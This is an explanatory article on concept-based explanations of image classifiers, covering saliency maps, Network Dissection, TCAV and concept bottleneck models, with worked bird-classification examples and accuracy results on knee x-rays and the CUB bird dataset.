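# Concept-based explanations of image models: human-labelled attributes and discovered patches

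## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that a person can recognise, called concepts. For example, a network might classify a photograph as a vehicle partly because wheels are visible, or grade a knee x-ray as severe arthritis partly because there is a bone spur. The approach belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Concepts can be attributes that people name in advance and label in the images, or recurring patterns that an algorithm finds in the images or in the network's internal numbers, which people then have to interpret.

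### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. A classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer below into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, the activations form a coarse grid whose cells correspond to regions of the image. Each cell holds one number per channel, and a channel (or unit) responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the image.

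ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, ends its last convolutional stage with 49 cells of 2,048 numbers each. It averages over the cells and multiplies the resulting 2,048 numbers by a table of weights to get one score for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It then predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets all the weights, and no one assigns a meaning to the numbers computed between the image and the scores.

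A common way to explain such a score is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. In its basic form, it takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the picture accordingly. A bright patch on a dog's head shows that those pixels affect the score for "dog", but not whether the shape of the eye, the texture of the fur or the colour is responsible, since all of these occupy the same pixels. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, describe this as the difference between where a network is looking and what it is seeing there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example in which fur counts for more than eyes, which is hard to guess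 from an ordinary heatmap of the same dog.

Heatmaps can also fail to show where the evidence lies. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a training set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture, and varied how often the word matched the animal or object. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the word or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the words and checked whether accuracy fell. They then showed saliency maps to 50 online workers and asked how much the picture and the word had mattered to the network. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This was a small, artificial test of two saliency methods by the inventors of a rival method. Still, the word sat in its own strip of pixels, so people should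 have been able to answer if the maps had made the location of the evidence clear.

### What counts as a concept

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function c that assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1. If c stands for "striped", then c(x) is 1 for a photograph x of a zebra, 0 for one of a blank wall, and perhaps 0.4 for one of a faintly ribbed jumper. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same definition and interprets the value as a probability. It objects that the usual wording, a "human-understandable text description", cannot be used in mathematics.

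The function lets researchers compare a network's version of "striped" with people's version, image by image. But the definition is very permissive. The brightness of the top left pixel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, satisfies it, and no one would offer that as an explanation. The requirement that a person can recognise the concept has to come from outside the formula, and Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's meaning requires separate evaluation.

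Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition of a concept. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that a precise definition "is not easy" and list three desirable properties instead. First, an example of the concept should be meaningful on its own, and different people should give it a similar meaning. Second, examples of the concept should resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. Third, the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. Asphalt under a police van has the first two properties but not the third, so whether it qualifies as a concept depends on the class being predicted.

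*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), found that researchers use the word "concept" for four different things: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples, stored examples or parts of them, and phrases taken from a description of a class.

The term "concept" is used loosely, and there is disagreement about whether a concept has to be recognisable to people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. If networks do rely on units that people have no words for, an explanation built only from recognisable properties will leave them out, while an explanation that includes them may not explain much to anybody. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised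 Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that many extraction methods do not reliably recover one "canonical" set of concepts, so we can't simply take a definitive list from the network. For an explanation addressed to a person, it is more useful to define a concept narrowly, as a property of an input that a person can recognise and that serves as a unit of explanation.

### Who supplies the concepts, and what the model does with them

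Methods differ in where their concepts come from. A labelled concept has a name from the start, along with examples marked as having or lacking it. A discovered concept is one that an algorithm finds without any concept labels, and it may be named later.

Concept-based explanations also differ in whether the model uses the concepts to make its decision. Some models compute concept values as a step towards their answer. Other explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are produced for a finished model whose builders did not consider concepts. This distinction is separate from whether the concepts are human-labelled or discovered, and all four combinations exist. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known models that decide through concepts use human labels.

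Models that base their decisions on labelled concepts are the oldest of the four kinds. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues identified faces by first predicting their attributes, and Lampert and colleagues did the same for animal species. Networks trained to predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate, and attributes remained in use mainly for tasks with few training examples, where a new class might share attributes with familiar ones. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks. ProtoPNet, a classifier that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, bases its decisions on discovered concepts by comparing parts of a new image with stored patches from training images. Among post hoc methods, Kim and colleagues' TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses labelled concepts, while Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE (Automated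 Concept-based Explanation) discovers concepts by grouping similar image segments.

| | The model decides through the concepts | The concepts explain a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| **People label the concepts** | Concept bottleneck model (Koh and colleagues) | TCAV (Kim and colleagues) |
| **An algorithm discovers the concepts** | ProtoPNet | ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues) |

Poeta and colleagues use the same grid to help readers choose a method, by asking whether they can modify the model and whether they have annotated concepts. Someone who must explain a model already in use can choose only from the post hoc methods in the right-hand column. These leave the model's accuracy unchanged, but they don't guarantee that the model makes any use of the concepts in the explanation. Methods in the left-hand column make the model's answer depend on the concept values by construction, but they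 require building or retraining the model. The division into rows is not strict, because some methods mix a few labelled concepts with discovered ones, and others have a language model write the list of concepts.

### Looking for a concept in a single unit

The simplest way to find a labelled concept in a trained network is to check its units one at a time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* using Broden, a dataset they merged from several image collections. It has labels for more than a thousand scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its activations over the whole dataset and scaled these up to image size to make a mask of where the unit responds. They then compared the mask with the labelled regions for each concept, dividing the area the two share by the total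 area they cover. If a unit's mask and the labelled lamps each cover 100 pixels and share 20, the score is 20/180, or about 0.11. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, a low threshold.

In AlexNet, an early deep classifier, colours and textures dominated the first layers, while more detectors for objects and parts turned up in the last convolutional layer. Human raters agreed with 71% of the labels that the method assigned there, but with only 37% in the first layer. (For labels that people had written, the figures were 91% and 82%.)

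Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of units would look just as meaningful as single units. They randomly rotated the activation space of that last layer, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though a matching adjustment in the later layers would keep the network's outputs exactly the same. The original units therefore lined up with human concepts more closely than random blends did, and the network's accuracy does not explain the difference.

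The method misses concepts that are absent from Broden or that the network spreads over many units. Poeta and colleagues report that a follow-up method, Net2Vec, identified concepts better from combinations of units than from the best single unit, which suggests that concepts spread over many units are common.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues look for a direction instead of a unit. A layer with m activations turns every image into a point in m-dimensional space. If images with stripes tend to lie on one side of that space, the direction towards them can stand for "striped", however many units it involves. TCAV finds the direction and then measures how a class score responds to it:

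1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images for contrast. For some concepts 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector v is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to it, pointing to the concept's side.
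4. Take an image x of the class under study, say a zebra, and compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. The dot product of this gradient with v is the sensitivity S(x), the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move along v.
5. Repeat for all the zebra images. The TCAV score is the share of them for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose the layer has just two activations. Random photographs cluster around (1, 1) and striped ones around (4, 5), with the same round spread. The separating line is then perpendicular to the difference between the cluster centres, (3, 4). Scaling that difference to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra photographs might give the following results.

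| Zebra photo | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.0 |
| D | (1, −2) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.0 |
| E | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of each value matters, so photo A counts for no more than photo E, although its class score is almost three times as sensitive. The gradients differ between photos because the layers above are not linear. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, the rest of the computation is a weighted sum, so every image has the same gradient and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, which makes it uninformative as a share.

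A random set of photographs also yields a vector with a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value expected from a direction unrelated to the class. At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test rejected "dotted" as a concept for zebras despite its high score.

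In the caption experiment, TCAV's scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched what the networks turned out to rely on when the captions were removed, which the heatmaps had not shown. On GoogLeNet and a second standard classifier, TCAV picked out red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and "female" for aprons, although "female" was not in the training labels. Kim and colleagues then tried it on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade scored rather high for grade 1, and the model often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the weight the model gave that sign at grade 1. This is about as good an outcome as an explanation can have, but it is a single case.

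The score measures only the response to a hypothetical nudge toward a concept, which doesn't establish that the model used the concept. For example, a nudge toward "striped" can raise the zebra score even for an image without stripes. The vector also captures anything else that distinguishes the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped images by closeness to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest. The user also has to think of the right concept to test, which Ghorbani and colleagues regard as the approach's main weakness.

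The network may also have no vector that represents the concept well. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers of this kind on an ordinary bird classifier to predict attributes such as wing colour. They made nearly three times as many errors as a network trained on the attributes from the start. A TCAV score from a poor vector still measures the network's response to some direction, but we can't tell whether that direction represents wing colour.

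## How does a concept bottleneck model work, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The builders of a concept bottleneck model reserve one number inside the network for each concept before training, so they don't have to search the finished network for it. Koh and colleagues write the model as ŷ = f(g(x)). The function g turns the image x into k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and f turns them into the answer ŷ. The hats mark predictions, while c and y without hats are the true concept values and the true answer. Because f receives nothing else from the image, two photographs that produce the same concept values get the same answer, however different they look.

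Almost any network can become a concept bottleneck model. The builders resize one layer to k neurons, one per concept, so that the layers up to and including it form g and the layers after it form f. To make each neuron represent its concept, they train the network with a concept loss, which grows with the gap between the j-th neuron's value and the label for the j-th concept. They also keep the usual task loss, which penalises wrong answers. The training images therefore need concept labels, but new images don't, because the model predicts their concepts.

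### One prediction by hand

Suppose a model has three concepts, "black wings", "red belly" and "cone-shaped beak", and must choose between three species. The photograph shows a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, in deep shade. From the pixels, g computes 0.9 for black wings, 0.3 for red belly and 0.2 for cone-shaped beak. The belly value is much too low because the red looks nearly black in the shade.

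Here f is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies each concept value by that species' weight for the concept, then adds up the results and a constant.

| Species | Black wings (0.9) | Red belly (0.3) | Cone-shaped beak (0.2) | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American crow | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −3 × 0.3 = −0.9 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Scarlet tanager | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | −2 | 0.5 |
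| Northern cardinal | −3 × 0.9 = −2.7 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | −2 | −3.5 |

The crow has the highest score, so the model's answer is "American crow", which is wrong. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. This gives 77% for the crow, 23% for the tanager and 0.4% for the cardinal.

The same table shows why the answer was crow. Wings and beak contribute equally to the crow and the tanager, so only the belly separates them. If r is the red-belly value, the crow leads by 3 − 6r, which is 1.2 at r = 0.3 and reaches zero at r = 0.5. "The answer was crow because the red-belly value was below 0.5" is therefore an exact account of what f did, given the other two values. It doesn't explain why g produced 0.3 for a red belly, and g is a deep network as hard to inspect as any other. But a person who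 can see the red belly can replace the 0.3 and recompute the scores, which was Koh and colleagues' main reason for reviving the design.

### Three ways to train it

Write xᵢ for the i-th training image, yᵢ for its correct answer and cᵢⱼ for its label on concept j. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes:

- Independent training fits the two functions separately. It chooses g to minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and it chooses f to minimise Σᵢ L_task(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). The function f learns from the true concept values and first meets predicted ones when the model is in use.
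- Sequential training fits g in the same way and then chooses f to minimise Σᵢ L_task(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). This lets f adapt to the mistakes that g tends to make.
- Joint training chooses f and g together to minimise Σᵢ [L_task(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)], where the weight λ is a positive number that the builders pick.

The weight λ sets how much a concept error matters compared with a wrong species prediction. In the tanager example, let each loss be the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the truth. The true concept values are 1, 1 and 0, so the concept losses are 0.11, 1.20 and 0.22, or 1.53 in total. The task loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.47. With λ = 1, the total is 3.00 and the two parts count about equally. With λ = 0.01, the total is 1.48, and the concepts contribute only 0.015. Almost any change to g that improves the species prediction then lowers the total,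 even if it makes the concept values less accurate. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is a standard network, while as λ grows without limit, they alone determine g, as in sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best task accuracy among those that preserved high concept accuracy. They chose 1 for their x-ray model and 0.01 for their bird model.

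*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as keeping concepts closest to their human meaning but creating a mismatch, because f trains on clean labels and then has to work with noisy predictions. Sequential training removes the mismatch. Joint training also adjusts the concepts to improve the final prediction, which can raise accuracy but allows the concept values to carry information beyond what their labels cover, a problem called leakage.

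When concepts are yes-or-no attributes, the builders also have to choose whether to give f raw scores or probabilities. A network first computes an unbounded score for each concept, called a logit, and a function called the sigmoid turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The hand calculation above used probabilities, but Koh and colleagues fed f the logits in their sequential and joint bird models. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder.

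### Knee x-rays and bird photographs

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where a data point is one knee at one visit. They divided the data by patient, so nobody's knees appeared in both the training and test sets. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity on x-rays. Radiologists assign grades from 0 to 4, but the researchers merged the two lowest, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

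The concepts are 10 clinical readings, each at a particular place in the knee. Four are of bone spurs, four of sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) and two of narrowing in the joint space. Radiologists use signs like these to decide on the grade, so this is close to an ideal case for a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other readings because at least 95% of the training x-rays lacked the sign, and including these readings made the grades less accurate. The dropped readings included cysts, so the finished model cannot use them in an explanation.

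Some concept labels are also assumptions. For most signs, the Initiative took readings only from participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. This is medically reasonable, but it ties some concept labels to the grade by rule, which may make the concepts look slightly more predictive than they would if every knee had been read.

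The bird photographs are a standard test set known as CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered its 11,788 pictures of 200 species from the photo site Flickr and paid online workers to annotate them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). For each picture, a worker answered 28 questions about the colour, pattern or shape of the bird's parts. The question about belly colour, for example, had 15 options, and the options for all 28 questions add up to 312 yes-or-no attributes.

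The workers were not bird experts, and only one of them labelled each attribute of each picture. One worker might label a belly red when another would label it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow picture. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112.

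The vote removes careless errors, but it also removes real differences between pictures. A female is labelled with the typical plumage of her species, and a bird photographed from the front is labelled with a tail pattern that isn't visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% among labels that the workers had marked as definite, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement. Uniform labels also give each species a fixed list of attributes, so a network that recognises the species can get the whole list right without any evidence of, say, the leg colour.

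### How much accuracy the bottleneck costs

For the x-rays, g was a ResNet-18 and f a small three-layer network. For the birds, g was an Inception-v3, another common image classifier, and f was a single linear layer, as in the hand calculation. The control was a standard model with the same layers but no concept loss. Koh and colleagues also trained a multitask model, which predicts the concepts as a side task but doesn't have to base its answer on them.

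| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | – | – |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of an error and give more weight to large ones. The bird figures are the proportions of predictions that were wrong.

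On the x-rays, the joint and sequential bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the standard model. The difference of 0.023 is larger than the variation between training runs, but small on a scale that spans three grades. On the birds, the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong, against 17.5% for the standard model. Models whose concepts were trained without regard to the species got about 24% wrong. The mismatch in independent training made no visible difference on the birds, where independent and sequential training did about equally well. It may have mattered a little on the x-rays, but the independent model's results varied too much between runs to be sure.

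Koh and colleagues call these accuracies comparable and see no trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. The bottleneck models compare less favourably with the multitask model, which used the same concept labels. It had the lowest error on the birds, at 16.2%. The joint bottleneck's error was 3.7 percentage points higher than that, but only 2.4 points higher than the standard model's. On the x-rays, the multitask model achieved most of the bottleneck models' improvement over the standard model, which suggests that the gain came mostly from the extra labels and only slightly from the bottleneck.

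Later comparisons found similar losses in accuracy on the bird photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured almost no difference between a plain network and a joint bottleneck. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured 73% for a plain network and 70% for a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also withheld most of the concepts, chosen at random, on CUB and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs.

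| Dataset | Concepts supplied | Plain network, accuracy | Joint bottleneck, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 species) | all 112 | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| CUB | a quarter | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| AwA2 (50 animals) | all 85 | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| AwA2 | a tenth | 89.3% | 76.3% |

The plain network doesn't use concepts, so an incomplete list doesn't affect it. The bottleneck loses about 15 points on the birds and 11 on the animals compared with its own result on the full list. The accuracy lost by using a bottleneck therefore depends on how much of the information needed for the answer is covered by the concept list, and a new project usually starts without a list that has already been tested on 200 bird species.

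Even the full list of bird attributes is less informative than these results suggest. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' original labels for the 112 attributes, without any images, the best one identified the species of only 37.5% of the birds. The original labels are noisy, and an image may show finer gradations than yes or no, so 37.5% isn't a firm upper limit. But it means that whether the bottleneck loses little accuracy on birds depends on using labels that are the same for every bird of a species, and so almost identify the species by themselves.

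### When the background changes

A standard network may learn to associate a species with a certain background, and fail when the background changes. Koh and colleagues suspected that a bottleneck would make this failure less likely. Many species share the attribute "black wings", so pictures with that label have many different backgrounds, and no single background predicts the label well.

To test this, they built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new scene. Each species got one randomly chosen type of scene, so all robins might have the sky behind them. For the test pictures they shuffled the scenes, so the robins might stand on grassy plains.

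The standard model got 62.7% of the test birds wrong. The joint and independent bottlenecks got 48.2% wrong, and the sequential one 49.6%. The bottlenecks did clearly better, but the joint model's species error was still more than twice its error on the ordinary photographs. Its concept error rose from 3.1% to 6.9%, so the background had evidently affected the attribute predictions too. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

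Other researchers have since lowered the error on TravelingBirds, with and without concepts. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 41.6% for a variant that also models how concepts relate to one another and to the classes. In *AIM* (2025), Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues used no concept labels. They started with ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer classifier that got 40.5% wrong on its own, and added a component that learns from the species labels alone which regions of the image to blank out before the final decision. The error fell to 22.6%. The networks differ too much to compare directly with the 2020 models, but protection against misleading backgrounds is a weak reason to collect concept labels if a method that needs none can provide it.

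### Reading the same concepts out of an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues used linear probes, the kind of classifier behind TCAV's concept vectors, to test whether a standard network already represents concepts such as bone spurs and wing colours. If it did, a post hoc method could read them out, and there would be little need to build them in. On the bird attributes, the probes made far more errors than the bottleneck models.

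The x-rays gave a similar result. On a scale where always guessing the average for each clinical reading would give an error of about 1, the bottleneck models had an error of 0.53 and the best probe on the standard model had 0.68. The correlation with the radiologists' readings was 0.84 for the bottlenecks and 0.72 for the probe. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, a design that encourages interpretable internal features without naming them in advance, also had an error of 0.68.

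The standard networks may still contain the information. A linear probe can only detect a concept that lies along one direction in a single layer, while the bottleneck's training could adjust many layers to suit the concepts. But TCAV relies on such a direction, so the doubt about its vectors for wing colour applies to the x-ray readings too.

Koh and colleagues add that even an accurate probe would not show that the network's answer depends on the concept. Testing this would require changing the activations so that only this concept changes, and nobody knows in general how to do that in an ordinary network. In a bottleneck model, it requires changing one number. They conclude that if practitioners already know which concepts matter, it is better to train with them than to hope to recover them later.

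### When a bottleneck should help

The x-ray results raise the question of how a restriction can improve a model. Koh and colleagues offer a partial answer for a much simpler case, in which every relationship is linear. The input consists of d random numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². They compare an independent bottleneck with a standard regression from input to target. The measure is excess error, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n goes to infinity,

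excess error of the bottleneck ÷ excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

The bound follows from a basic property of linear regression. With many examples, the excess error is roughly the number of weights times the noise variance, divided by n. The standard model estimates d weights from a target that contains both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. The bottleneck's first stage estimates d weights from the concepts, which contain only the concept noise, so it adds dσ_C²/n. The target's own noise affects only the second stage, which has just k weights and adds at most kσ_Y²/n. Dividing the bottleneck's total by the standard model's gives the bound.

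A bottleneck should therefore help most when the concepts are few compared with the size of the input and their labels are much less noisy than the target. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features and a target four times as noisy as the concepts, the bound is (0.01 × 4 + 1)/5, or about 0.21, so the bottleneck has at most about a fifth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are instead four times as noisy as the target, the bound is (0.01 + 4)/5, or about 0.80, and the bottleneck may help little.

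In this setting, the bottleneck can't do worse than the standard model as long as there are fewer concepts than inputs, because the analysis assumes that the concepts contain all the information the input has about the target. The experiments that withheld concepts show how much this result depends on that assumption. The comparison also favors the bottleneck by giving it concept labels that the standard model never gets.

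Applied loosely to the two datasets, the bound fits the birds better than the knees. Once the attributes are uniform within a species, there is almost no noise between attributes and species, so σ_Y² is close to zero, the bound is close to 1, and we would expect no gain. For the knees, two radiologists graded each x-ray and had a procedure for settling certain disagreements, while a single radiologist read most of the concepts. The concept labels may well be the noisier ones, in which case we would expect little gain from the bound, but the bottleneck did better. Real networks are not linear regressions, and Koh and colleagues present the analysis only as a sketch.

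### What the labels cost

The biggest drawback of a concept bottleneck model is the labelling it requires before training. For the bird pictures, workers had to answer 28 questions about each of 11,788 images, or about 330,000 questions in total. Their answers produced nearly 3.7 million yes-or-no values, compared with 11,788 species labels.

Mistakes in those values also lower accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped randomly chosen labels in CUB before training.

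| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

With 112 attributes, a concept accuracy of 85% means about 16 wrong values per picture, compared with 4 for the model that Park and colleagues trained on clean labels. When they corrupted only the concept labels, accuracy fell nearly as far as when they also corrupted the species labels, so the damage came almost entirely from the concepts. Human annotators don't err at random, so the table can't be used to predict the effect of a particular team's mistakes. But it does suggest why Koh and colleagues preferred uniform labels to the workers' original answers, even though the vote discards information.

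Concept labels can reduce the number of images a model needs. On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it. On the birds there was no comparable saving, and the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the standard one when data were scarce. Even on the x-rays, the bottleneck needed more labels in total. A quarter of the 21,340 training x-rays, with ten concepts and a grade for each, comes to almost 59,000 labels, nearly three times the standard model's 21,340. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new data point may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an x-ray can note a few more signs at little extra cost.

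## Can a person fix a prediction by correcting its concepts?

An intervention changes one or more predicted concept values and recomputes the answer. In the scarlet tanager example, the model answered "American crow" because it gave the red belly a value of only 0.3. A birdwatcher who can see the red despite the shade would change that value to 1 and run f again.

| Species | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
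|---|---|---|---|---|
| American crow | 1.7 | −0.4 | 77% | 5% |
| Scarlet tanager | 0.5 | 2.6 | 23% | 94% |
| Northern cardinal | −3.5 | −2.1 | 0.4% | 1% |

The birdwatcher doesn't need to know what a scarlet tanager is. Koh and colleagues expect interventions to be most useful in cases like this, where people can recognise the concepts more easily than the answer. But the birdwatcher has to change the right concept. Raising "black wings" from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.2 to both the crow and tanager scores, so the answer would still be crow.

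The edit works because f gets no information about the image except the concept values. In a multitask model, changing a concept value has no effect on the answer. Some builders add a direct path from the image to the answer to make up for missing concepts. That path may also carry information about the belly, so editing the belly value would correct only part of what the model uses.

### Editing probabilities and raw scores

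If f takes yes/no values or probabilities, the corrected value is 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models take logits instead. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to a logit of −0.85, but a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so the user has to pick a finite number. A larger number moves the species scores further.

To mark a concept as present, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data, and to mark it as absent, they used the 5th percentile. This rule is rough because an attribute that only 10 of the 200 species share is present in about 5% of the pictures, so its 95th percentile lies near the boundary between pictures with and without it. The joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, although it was less accurate without them. The x-ray models did not need this rule because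 they predict each clinical reading on the radiologists' scale, so the researchers could copy the reading in directly.

### What happened when the corrections were perfect

On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after correcting several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours. Koh and colleagues chose the bird groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the picture.

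The independently trained models gained the most from corrections. Their f had learned from true concept values, which are what an intervention supplies. On the x-rays, the independent model did slightly worse than the others when no concepts were corrected, but better when all ten were.

Two further experiments showed that an accurate model can still respond badly to corrections. A joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on the concept labels, got slightly worse when it received the true concept values. Its own concept values had drifted from the clinical readings, and f had adapted to the drifted values. Replacing the three-layer f with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, although the models had similar task and concept accuracies beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the linear layer had this effect.

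All of these corrections came from an oracle, a program that looks up the recorded labels, and not from a person. For the birds, the recorded labels are the majority labels for the species, which makes the test very generous. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), correcting all the bird attributes reduced the error to zero, as one would expect if the attributes almost identify the species. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concepts labelled by dermatologists, about 29% of the answers were still wrong even after all the concepts were corrected. The knee x-rays are a fairer test than the birds because most of their concept readings come from a single radiologist and so include some human error. Koh and colleagues take the knee x-ray result as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either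 alone, but say that showing this would require studies with people.

An intervention also changes only the model's estimate of a concept, so its effect on the prediction is not evidence of cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not cure the patient's arthritis.

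### Which concept to ask about first

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of the questions matters. Shin and colleagues compared several ways to choose the next concept. One picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Another picks the concept whose correction would be expected to change the answer most. With ŷ as the current class probabilities and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ as the probabilities after setting concept j to 0 or 1, its score is

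(1 − ĉⱼ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉⱼ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the tanager example, both rules ask about the belly first.

| Concept | Predicted value | Distance from 0.5 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Red belly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

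Correcting the least certain concepts first halved the error on the birds after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. When each question covered a whole group of attributes, the saving was smaller, and halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. On the skin photographs, ordering by expected change worked best, but its advantage over random order was also smaller.

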